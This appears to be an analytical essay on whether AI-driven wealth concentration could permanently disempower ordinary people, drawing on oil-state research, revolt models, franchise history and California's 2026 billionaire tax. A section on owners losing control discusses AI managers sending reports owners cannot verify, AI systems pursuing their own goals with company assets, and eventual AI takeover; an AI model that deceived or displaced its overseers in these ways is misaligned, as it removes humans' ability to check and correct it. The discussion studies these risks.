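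Oil states differ greatly in how well their citizens fare, however. The Intelligence Curse cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared for their survival; Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion.

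Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. They would see it as a sign of the curse if the share from taxes on companies, which was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022, rose to the share that natural resources provide in Norway (about 30%), the Democratic Republic of Congo (about a third) or Saudi Arabia (75%). But Norway and Congo have almost the same share, even though Norway is one of the world's best-governed countries and Congo one of its poorest, so the share alone is little help in predicting how a government will treat its people.

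### When revolt pays

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a society where a rich minority rules and the majority can't vote but can revolt. In this model, the rich make concessions when the majority would otherwise gain from revolting.

Acemoglu (2024) gives the simplest version of the revolt model in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. The rich receive a share θ of national income, and everyone else receives 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of income and leaves the majority with 1 − μ. The majority therefore gains from revolting when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, that is, when the share the rich receive is larger than the share a revolt would destroy (θ > μ).

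AI might make revolts more likely to fail, so a useful version needs a probability of success, p. Acemoglu's simplest case has no such term, and the condition below adds it. If a failed revolt leaves the majority with nothing, revolt pays when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

In each row of the table, a revolt would destroy 20% of income (μ = 0.2).

| Share of the rich (θ) | Chance of success (p) | Majority's share without revolt | Expected share from revolt | Result |
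|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.56 | The rich make concessions |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.56 | The rich make larger concessions |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | The rich concede nothing |

In the first case, the majority can expect to get more from a revolt than it already has, so the rich have to give something up. In the last case, the majority has only a fifth of national income, but it would probably lose even that if it revolted.

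The middle row shows that inequality alone strengthens the majority's threat, because poorer people have less to lose. If concessions are permanent and taxation has no costs, the rich have to give up 6% of national income in the first case and 36% in the second. The threat would disappear only if a revolt's chance of success fell below 25% when the rich receive 80% of income, or below about 6% when they receive 95%. AI that makes revolt somewhat harder while also making the rich much richer could therefore lead to larger concessions. The fourth premise holds only if AI makes revolt nearly hopeless.

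AI might make revolts easier to defeat. Drago and Laine expect surveillance to spot almost any threat to a government, and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings. The formula's destruction term, the damage a revolt would do, is harder to predict. Stopping work would do less damage in an economy that hardly needed workers, but fighting could wreck the data centres and power lines that produced nearly everything. The formula also treats the majority as one person, but real rebels risk their lives while others wait to see who wins, which is why revolts are rare even where most people would gain.

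Rulers' promises to protesters are hard to believe because revolts are rare. A ruler who offers higher benefits to a crowd in the capital can cut them when the crowd goes home. Suppose a serious threat arises in one year out of ten, and people value next year's income at 95% of this year's. In Acemoglu's model, a benefit that the rich pay only in threatening years is then worth about 15% as much to the protesters as the same benefit paid every year. Giving people the vote solves this problem, because the majority can then set taxes in quiet years too.

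Acemoglu and Robinson think Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote largely in response to unrest. The events of 1848 are a useful test of this explanation, because a revolution in one country can frighten rulers elsewhere. After revolutions in France and parts of Germany that year, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But liberal ideas also spread between these countries, so we can't tell from the reforms alone whether fear or those ideas persuaded the rulers.

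Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, and they don't automatically lose it when they can no longer threaten to revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the danger is that the rich take power back in a coup. The rich have more to gain from a coup when inequality is high, because voters then choose higher taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson don't consider this a serious threat in established rich democracies. But coups usually fail if too few soldiers and officials cooperate, and AI could reduce the number the plotters need.

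### Whether oil wealth blocks democracy

If governments that need their citizens less also respond to them less, oil wealth should make countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It compared how democratic each country was, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the value of its fuel exports five years earlier. It controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been before. A country whose fuel exports were worth 40% of its GDP scored about 1.4 points lower than an otherwise similar country with none.

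Ross describes several ways oil could have this effect. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends them. They can buy loyalty, pay for larger security forces, and keep independent groups from forming. Oil can also make a country rich without giving most people the education and specialised skills that strengthen their position against elites. AI might similarly weaken people's position if it made those skills less valuable.

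The evidence came mostly from comparing different countries, and countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011) extended this kind of comparison back to 1800 and found no sign that oil or minerals harmed democracy. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

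Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries could not have shown the effect. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 worth per person count as oil producers. The result holds in Haber and Menaldo's data, even with their controls for lasting differences between countries. Lall reached the same conclusion after correcting for missing data.

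Even so, the effect may be largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, as Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Small principalities with oil were more likely to survive as separate states, while similar ones without it became parts of larger countries. A list of today's countries therefore includes the autocracies that had oil and leaves out many that didn't. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no resource curse. Mexico and Indonesia, both large oil producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

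Guyana is a recent test of whether oil wealth weakens democracy. ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. The country's democracy has been in trouble since the discovery. After losing an election in 2020, the government refused to hand over power for five months. But Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame a winner-takes-all political system in an ethnically divided country, where disputed elections were common long before the discovery. Their study relies partly on 11 interviews, and it can't rule out a slower effect from oil because Guyana has had large oil revenues for only a few years.

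Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains a model democracy. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, cautions that other countries may not be able to copy Norway, because it already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and critical media when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

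Ross concluded in a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This narrow version of the claim has the most support. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies, where most of the leading AI companies outside China are based.

### How AI differs from oil

Oil seems to have strengthened autocrats only once their governments controlled the profits. AI profits go mainly to private companies and their shareholders. A government that taxed these profits would depend less on its citizens but more on the companies, which would gain structural power. The result would be closer to rule by the companies' owners than to a Gulf monarchy. A government that owned the AI systems would be more like an oil state, so it would be especially important who controlled that government.

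A government can grow rich from oil exports even if its own people have nothing to spend. AI companies earn much of their money from customers at home, directly or through other firms, so they have some interest in those customers having money to spend. Drago and Laine argue that this may not last. The owners of land, energy, chips and robots could trade mostly with one another and produce whatever they themselves wanted. No economy has ever worked that way, but full automation would also require an economy unlike any that has existed.

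Other differences make AI more worrying than oil. An oil state still needs clerks to run its ministries and police to guard its wells, and those police are people with families. Norway gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, so its government has always needed productive citizens. AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers together, which no rentier state has been able to do. Oil also runs out, or loses its value as the world changes fuels, while AI gives rulers no such deadline. Saudi Arabia is trying to diversify its economy before its oil income declines, and has loosened some restrictions on women at the same time.

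The oil studies therefore test only part of the premise. They show what can happen when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, but not when it also stops needing their work and obedience.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and strikers

The history of voting rights gives some evidence on those other kinds of dependence. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Most Swedish men got the vote in 1909. Near the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men, including servicemen as young as 19, and took it away for five years from many men who had refused to fight. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

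Military service didn't always bring rights. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in each world war, but most of those who lived in the South could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. People also haven't lost the vote when conscription ended. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and no government has since tried to raise the voting age. Rights may therefore outlast the need that helped create them, though the government still needed Americans' work and taxes after the draft ended.

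The link between taxes and representation is also uneven. Ross cites historians who trace the power of parliaments in England and France to kings' attempts to raise money. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad seems to have increased pressure for representation in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury, also cited by Ross, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand democracy. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but did not produce parliaments. Taxpayers may need an assembly or a party to bargain through before their money gives them influence.

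Strikes are the clearest case of people withholding something their government needs. In April 1893, a general strike in Belgium persuaded parliament to give all adult men at least one vote, within days of rejecting the idea. In Finland, then part of the Russian Empire, a general strike in 1905 led the next year to equal voting rights for men and women. But when Belgian workers struck again in 1902 to end the extra votes that richer and better-educated men still had, they failed, and they got equal votes only after the First World War.

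Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so AI could weaken them by replacing workers. During a long transition, some workers could gain leverage, because automated systems may depend on a small number of electricians, chip technicians and data centre engineers. These workers could halt a great deal of activity by striking, as coal miners and dockers once could. However, their interests might differ from those of people who had already lost their jobs, and owners would have a strong reason to automate these workers' jobs next.

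### Votes won by other means

Governments have also extended rights to people who had little power to force them to. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by a similar margin. The men faced no threat of revolt, and women had worked and paid taxes for generations without getting the vote. The result changed mostly because men's views of what was fair had changed.

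Competition between politicians can have the same effect. Britain's Conservatives opposed a Liberal plan to extend the vote in 1866, then took office and passed a much broader extension the following year, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Demonstrators had torn down the railings of Hyde Park in the meantime, so supporters of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory can cite this case as evidence too. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) describes another explanation, modernisation theory, in which economic growth leads to democracy.

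Acemoglu rejects the idea that societies become democratic because they grow wiser. He argues that this doesn't explain why reform came when it did, and that democracy usually arises during intense conflict. His objection is fair for the first extensions of the vote but less convincing for later ones, such as Switzerland's, where democratic institutions already existed and the people who had the vote could choose to share it.

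Pensioners show that voters can have political influence without economic leverage. Most no longer work, and governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Yet politicians rarely dare to cut those benefits, because older people vote in large numbers and have strong organisations behind them. If AI left most people in a similar position, elections might protect them too. But pensioners live in countries where other people still work and pay for the benefits. They can also say they earned their pensions by working, which people who had never had a job could not.

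People also have to enforce election results. Guyana's government gave up power in 2020, after losing the election, because of pressure at home and from abroad. A government that could rely on machines to provide its revenue and control the streets would find that kind of pressure easier to resist.

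## Whether unequal influence could grow into disempowerment

In Persson and Sundell's European data, policy matched the views of the rich only 3.4 percentage points more often than those of the poor. Extrapolating that gap can't show whether the poor will lose all their power, because how often policy matches a group's views doesn't measure how much power the group has. Branham and colleagues found that majorities of poor and affluent Americans wanted the same outcome on 82% of the policies in Gilens's data. A government that always obeyed the affluent majority would still have given the poor majority what it wanted on those policies, even though the poor would have had no influence. Even a much wider gap might do little lasting harm if voters could close it at the next election.

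The fifth premise is that, past some point, voters could no longer do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) doesn't count relying on AI, or handing decisions to it for a while, as permanent disempowerment.

A modest bias towards the rich could become permanent if wealth and influence increased each other enough that both kept growing, or if the bias crossed a threshold beyond which the organisations that restrain the rich collapsed. The majority could also lose its means of reversing policy even if the gap in influence had never grown much, perhaps because officials stopped carrying out election results. A permanent loss of power always requires the majority to lose those means, and a growing gap is only one way that could happen.

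### When the loop settles and when it runs away

Owners can use wealth to gain influence, then use influence to get lower taxes or weaker competition, which makes them richer still. Suppose AI raises their share of national income by 10 percentage points, and the extra influence gets them policies that raise it by another 5. The loop's *gain* is then 0.5, because each round adds half as much as the one before. A round might be one election cycle or a whole decade. If the gain stays the same and is below 1, the loop eventually settles:

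total rise = first rise / (1 − gain)

| Gain | Rise in each of the first five rounds (points) | Total after five rounds | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 | 19 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 | 34 | Settles at 50 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 74 | Grows until owners have nearly everything |

A feedback loop that settles can still do a lot of damage. With a gain of 0.8, each rise causes a further rise 0.8 times as large, and the total rise is five times the original one.

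Campaign spending alone probably gives a gain far below 1. Suppose owners earn 7% a year on their capital and win a cut in the tax on those earnings from 30% to 20%. Their after-tax return rises from 4.9% to 5.6%, which makes their fortunes 14% larger after 20 years. If they had been matching their opponents' spending, the simple contest formula implies that spending 14% more would raise their chance of winning another such cut from 50% to 53%. That extra 3-point chance of another 14% increase adds about 0.5% to their expected wealth, so the gain is roughly 0.03. Owners could do much better with a policy that removed their competitors, such as a licensing rule that only the largest AI companies could meet.

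Large fortunes may also grow faster than small ones without help from politics. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest US university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. AI could remove this advantage. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and wealth would stop concentrating.

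The studies of inequality and policy found no clear sign that the gap in influence widens as incomes diverge. That is mild evidence against a runaway loop, but the studies tested only whether wealth raises influence, their margins of error were wide, and the gain could change. Suppose the gain is 0.6 while owners receive less than 40% of income, but rises to 1.2 above that because unions and independent newspapers can no longer cover their costs. If owners start at 20% and AI gives them 7 more points, their share settles at 37.5%. If AI gives them 9 points, their share passes 40% in the fifth round and then accelerates. Researchers who studied the country before that point would have measured a gain of 0.6 and seen no sign of the coming acceleration.

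Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists. Kulveit and colleagues called finding one a research priority in 2025, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists it. The paper warns that human control might shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until it was gone.

### What could hold the loop back

Equal votes are the most obvious check, because the richer the owners become, the more everyone else could gain by taxing them. When the top 1% receive 18.8% of income, as in the earlier example, a 10% tax on their income could raise everyone else's by 2.3%. If they received 40.4%, the same tax could raise it by 6.8%.

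In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. They consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, and answer that humans would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could tax A-corps, ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour.

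Kulveit doubts that formal power of this kind will always remain real. In a reply to the critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he gives the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from customs collectors of about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The office still bears his title, but he no longer has either power. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. Voters who lost power the same way would at least notice.

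Disagreements among the rich are a less reliable protection. Albertus (2016) argues that the wealthy backers of a dictatorship usually abandon it when they are threatened by rivals from another industry rather than by the poor. This may help explain why income inequality predicts democratisation weakly at best. Owners of farmland or energy companies might similarly turn against a government that served only AI companies. But Albertus argues that elites who give up a dictatorship often do so on terms that protect their own interests. Rivals who disagree about AI regulation can also unite against higher taxes on capital.

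Public anger may do more to slow disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for modelling only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leaving out protest, organised resistance and conflict. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than the displaced workers of earlier periods. Hollywood's writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The midterm results suggest that hostility to AI companies can make their allies lose elections.

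However, backlash has to start in time. If it lowers the loop's gain from 1.2 to 0.8 at the start, the loop settles. If it begins only after five rounds, owners have already gained 74 points, and little remains to protect. The paper's historical example of backlash is the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery. AI companies could also gain popular support from employees, suppliers and towns that depended on them, a group the paper calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc.

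More hopefully, according to the same paper, a loss of power in one country need not become global, because countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws. Majorities elsewhere could learn from that loss, but their countries might find it hard to compete with one that had put AI in charge of more of its economy and army.

AI might help the majority by making it easier to organise and to follow politics. An assistant could tell a nurse which vote in the legislature affects her pension and draft her letter about it. But officials take letters seriously partly because writing them takes effort, and they may ignore a million letters that took no effort to write. Owners would have assistants as well. In a discussion of Zvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that even perfectly loyal personal assistants might not solve collective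 action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. The co-author was unsure and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might race to make threats that left no room for a settlement.

### Two majorities that regained power

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than its logic. It argues that institutions already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume. Institutions have served people far worse in the past, and majorities have still won power back.

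Under Sweden's local election rules from 1862, people who paid more tax had more votes, and companies could vote too. In 1871 there were 54 rural municipalities where one voter had more than half the votes. Local votes also helped determine who sat in the upper house of parliament, so the rich could use their extra votes to protect the system. According to Bengtsson's *The Swedish Sonderweg in Question*, few western European countries in 1900 had voting laws as unequal as Sweden's, and the gap between its rich and poor was wider than in the United States.

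That loop broke within two decades, although it had looked very strong. Reforms that took effect in 1909 limited each person to 40 local votes, and in 1918 parliament agreed to abolish the extra votes. Women first voted in a parliamentary election in 1921. The Social Democrats then governed almost without interruption from 1932 to 1976, and Sweden became one of the world's most equal countries.

Bengtsson credits this to exceptionally well-organised popular movements that grew after 1870, rather than to an old Swedish tradition of equality. He told Lund University that the voting laws may have helped by setting nearly the whole population against a small elite. Farmers were slow to join, though. In *The social origins of democracy in Sweden*, Bengtsson finds that they did not organise independently of nobles and landowners until the 1920s.

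It is hard to say how much strikes contributed to the reforms. More than 100,000 workers stopped work for three days in May 1902 to demand the vote, but they didn't get it that year. A much larger general strike in 1909, mainly over wages, ended in defeat, and the unions lost about half their members. The upper house gave way in December 1918, a month after revolution had toppled the German emperor, when Swedish conservatives had reason to fear a revolution too. AI could weaken both strikes and revolts, but not necessarily the temperance societies and independent churches that gave many Swedes their first experience of running meetings and electing leaders. However, all these movements relied partly on small contributions from wage earners.

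Wealth was also concentrated in the United States during the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. State legislatures chose US senators, often under pressure from railways and other large companies. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax. The next year, business donors helped William McKinley outspend William Jennings Bryan at least five to one and win the presidency.

The reforms of the Progressive Era followed within 20 years. Congress banned company donations to federal campaigns in 1907, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. In 1913, constitutional amendments permitted a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly. Some of the owners' allies in the Senate had backed the income tax amendment in 1909, expecting the states to reject it.

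Workers' leverage explains some of this. As winter approached during a coal strike in 1902, President Theodore Roosevelt pressed mine owners to accept arbitration, and the miners won a 10% pay rise. But federal troops had broken the Pullman railway strike eight years earlier. Journalists, farmers and middle-class reformers did much to win direct elections and limits on company donations without needing to strike.

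The top rate of the new US income tax was only 7% in 1913, but it reached 77% in 1918, when the government needed money and soldiers for the First World War. Voters and reformers had already won the power to tax the rich, but the government used that power heavily only when it depended on mass mobilisation. If AI fights future wars, governments may not need mass mobilisation and so may have less reason to tax the rich heavily.

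The same decades also produced a long-lasting loss of power. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. This happened even though employers still needed Black workers and elections continued. Restoring Black Louisianans' vote took about 60 years, a mass movement and intervention by the federal government, which was more powerful than the state that had excluded them. If AI disempowered most people in every powerful country, they could not count on a more powerful government to help them.

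Sweden and Progressive Era America therefore count against the idea that a strong political bias towards the rich necessarily becomes permanent. They are weaker evidence about AI, because governments in both countries had to consider that workers, taxpayers and soldiers might refuse to cooperate. Organisation, competition between politicians and a free press also contributed a great deal, and might survive automation, but no historical case shows a majority recovering power without any leverage of the first kind.

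### How owners could lose control too

If the owners of AI systems ruled, those systems would still do what some humans wanted. For everyone to lose control, the owners would have to lose it too. Much of the published criticism of gradual disempowerment concerns this step.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect people whose work has no value, but expects power to pass to a few capital owners, executives and officials. Humans would still own the capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. The essay guesses that humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose control of *aligned* AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, as to suffer extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It treats the deliberate seizure of power with AI as a separate and more worrying risk. In an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues'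 paper, another critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Most shareholders today have little idea what their companies do, yet they still make money from them.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) notes that European aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. They could have bought the new factories and railways, but most of the growth went to newcomers, and within 200 years the aristocracy hardly mattered. If existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they still have half of it after 69 rounds, but if they lose 10%, they fall below half after seven. Beren thinks that newcomers probably capture more than half of the value in practice, and that faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

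But the newcomers who overtook the aristocrats were people, and the law let them own factories. AI systems can't own anything today, so any wealth today's owners lost would go to other humans. One of Kulveit's co-authors considers this lack of AI rights the most important of the safeguards that a critic listed, and expects it to be the first to start breaking down. That might happen without any campaign for AI rights. Arbel and colleagues note that the human owner of a successful A-corp might find it worthwhile to pay the AI systems running it a "salary" by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals.

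*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that AI systems would probably save little. People can make more chips quickly, so competition between AI systems could push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. A commenter answers that competition hasn't stopped some companies from making profits, reinvesting them and growing. Taxing an AI system might be as hard as taxing a multinational company, since both can disguise consumption as business spending.

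Owners could lose control long before they lost their wealth. Beren points out that shareholders already struggle to supervise managers, who know far more about the business. AI managers would work faster and coordinate better, in industries that no human understood. An owner may have the legal right to replace them, but that right is of little use if the owner can't tell a true report from a false one, or if every available replacement behaves the same way.

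Critics respond that an aligned AI system would report truthfully, so this scenario assumes misalignment. Kulveit answers that it depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If the US government's AI systems served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. If they served the state as an institution, they might pursue its interests while every human in it only signed what the systems produced. No particular person would then be in charge, even though nobody had disobeyed an order.

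Competition could also force owners to give up control knowingly. A company that checks every AI decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds it hard to see why a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would let competition go that far, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the leaders might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits of holding back. An owner might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI systems take over afterwards. Owners who refused such a bargain could fall behind those who took it.

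Even so, people can delegate decisions without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It also describes three forms of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales's work: AI systems could dominate people, stop them from getting what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. A billionaire could be safe and comfortable and still have lost power in this last sense.

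Research on the political influence of the rich provides almost no evidence about whether unequal influence will grow into disempowerment, because it compares groups of humans. Proof that governments obeyed billionaires would, if anything, show that some humans were still in charge. Tests of whether AI systems follow instructions when nobody can check their work, and records of how often managers overrule those systems, would be more relevant.

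The influence of the rich could still indirectly change the odds that humans lose control of AI. Owners who can block regulation can block audits and requirements for human approval, including those that would protect them from their own systems. Concentrated ownership could also reduce the danger, because five owners can agree to slow down more easily than five hundred. Rule by owners could therefore last without ever leading to the loss of human control.

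## Ways to keep wealth from deciding policy

Taxes, public ownership and competition law limit how much AI wealth reaches a few owners, while campaign finance and lobbying rules limit how much political influence that wealth buys. Constitutional rights, compulsory voting and citizens' assemblies could protect people's power when governments no longer need their work. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) recommends reducing inequality and protecting democracy together, because rich elites can weaken a democracy, which then struggles to tax them.

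### Taxing the owners of AI

The best thing to tax may change as AI improves. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on AI services, such as a token tax, could at first reduce income inequality more than a tax on capital, provided the government shares the money equally. But under full automation, they expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of chips and robots. A token tax would then raise very little relative to the size of the economy, while a tax on capital would still work.

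AI profits may also be too small at first to compensate the workers whose wages AI has lowered. In Jackson and Kanik's model of an AI monopoly, the government initially has to tax people whose pay is rising, such as AI engineers, as well as the monopolist's profits. Later the profits grow enough to cover the compensation on their own.

The main objection to taxing capital is that it discourages investment and drives capital abroad. Owners who can threaten to move their capital have power even if they never do it. One partial answer, which Growiec and colleagues take from an earlier proposal, is to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales. A company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Dubai would then owe as much as before, as long as its American sales didn't fall. It might still invest less, for example by building fewer data centres, if it kept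 less of what they earned.

Competition law reduces profits but doesn't change who owns the companies. After Standard Oil was broken up in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept shares in the 34 companies that replaced it and grew richer as the shares rose in price. Breaking up an AI company could free a government from relying on a single supplier but leave its founder just as able to fund campaigns.

### California's tax on billionaires

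California's Proposition 40, which voters rejected in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time tax on billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The 5% rate would have applied to their whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. The tax would generally have excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. Billionaires would have paid in 2027, or over five years at extra cost, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care.

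The California Budget & Policy Center counts roughly 250 billionaires in the state with a combined wealth of $2 trillion, so a 5% tax on that wealth would raise $100 billion if nobody avoided it. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, was more cautious and predicted "tens of billions of dollars" in *Proposition 40* (2026).

A health care workers' union, SEIU-UHW, sponsored the tax. The main committee against it, Building a Better California, had spent more than $304 million by 20 October, according to *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure* (Hong, 2026). Brin, the Google co-founder, gave the committee $102 million. But *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall* (Lin, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite side from Brin.

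Brin's donation was small compared with what he stood to lose. In *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million*, Rogelberg writes that Brin could have owed about $13 billion. Spending $102 million was worth it if it lowered his chance of having to pay by at least 0.8 percentage points.

Only about $118.5 million of the committee's $304 million went directly towards opposing the tax. The rest supported two rival ballot measures. Proposition 41 would have made the tax revenue harder to spend, and Proposition 42 would have banned new state taxes on personal property, including financial assets. Either measure could have blocked the tax by receiving more votes than it, even if a majority had also voted for the tax.

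The rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures, according to *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026). The union then had little left to answer advertisements that called the tax a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

Some of the richest Californians had already left. Google's other co-founder, Larry Page, could have avoided nearly $15 billion in tax by moving to Florida, according to *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (Lake, 2026). *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) estimates that publicly confirmed departures removed 28.6% of the wealth the tax would have covered. That estimate may be too high, because announcing a move doesn't end legal residence. Economists who helped design the tax think Brin, for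 example, probably still counted as a resident on the key date.

Jaros and Rauh expected the tax to raise only about $30 billion. They also expected California to end up $38.9 billion worse off in today's money, because billionaires who left would stop paying income tax there. That result depends on how long they stay away. Lin estimates the lost income tax at $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year, and even at $3.5 billion, the losses would take more than eight years to cancel out the $30 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year.

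The economists Jasper Boll, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman argue that it is inconsistent to treat the tax as a one-off but the departures as permanent. They estimate that if every billionaire left for good, the lost income tax would take about 25 years to reach $100 billion. Saez gave unpaid advice on the tax's design. Their argument depends on whether billionaires would have believed that the state would never tax their wealth again, and nobody could have guaranteed that it wouldn't.

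Moving out of California also doesn't end a billionaire's influence over the state. According to a count Hong cites, more than 70 current and former California billionaires put $612 million into the state's elections in the 2026 cycle.

Voters also rejected Proposition 41 but approved Proposition 42 by about 2.6 percentage points. ABC News reports that state legislators can't override Proposition 42, so only another ballot measure can remove it. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) point out in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that Proposition 42 also rules out the differently designed asset taxes that some Democratic opponents of Proposition 40 might have accepted.

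In the same election, Californians indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, so they hadn't turned against taxing the rich altogether. But an income tax largely misses founders' unsold shares.

### Income without power

If governments collect money from AI, they could pay it to everyone, but that would make people richer without necessarily giving them power, as Alaska's experience suggests. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend.

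In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of the dividend money, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 per person to $1,022. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. In 2018 voters elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised much larger payments, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. Electing him did not restore the old formula, partly because the legislature needed the money for schools and other services.

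Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to have stopped people working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring about economic growth, but a payment large enough to replace wages could have a very different effect.

A basic income can shrink as a share of capital income even if politicians never cut it. Suppose it starts at 10% of all capital income and rises 2% a year while capital income grows 10% a year. After 20 years, it is only 2.2% of capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for such slow growth. The researchers prefer *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income, so payments grow automatically with it.

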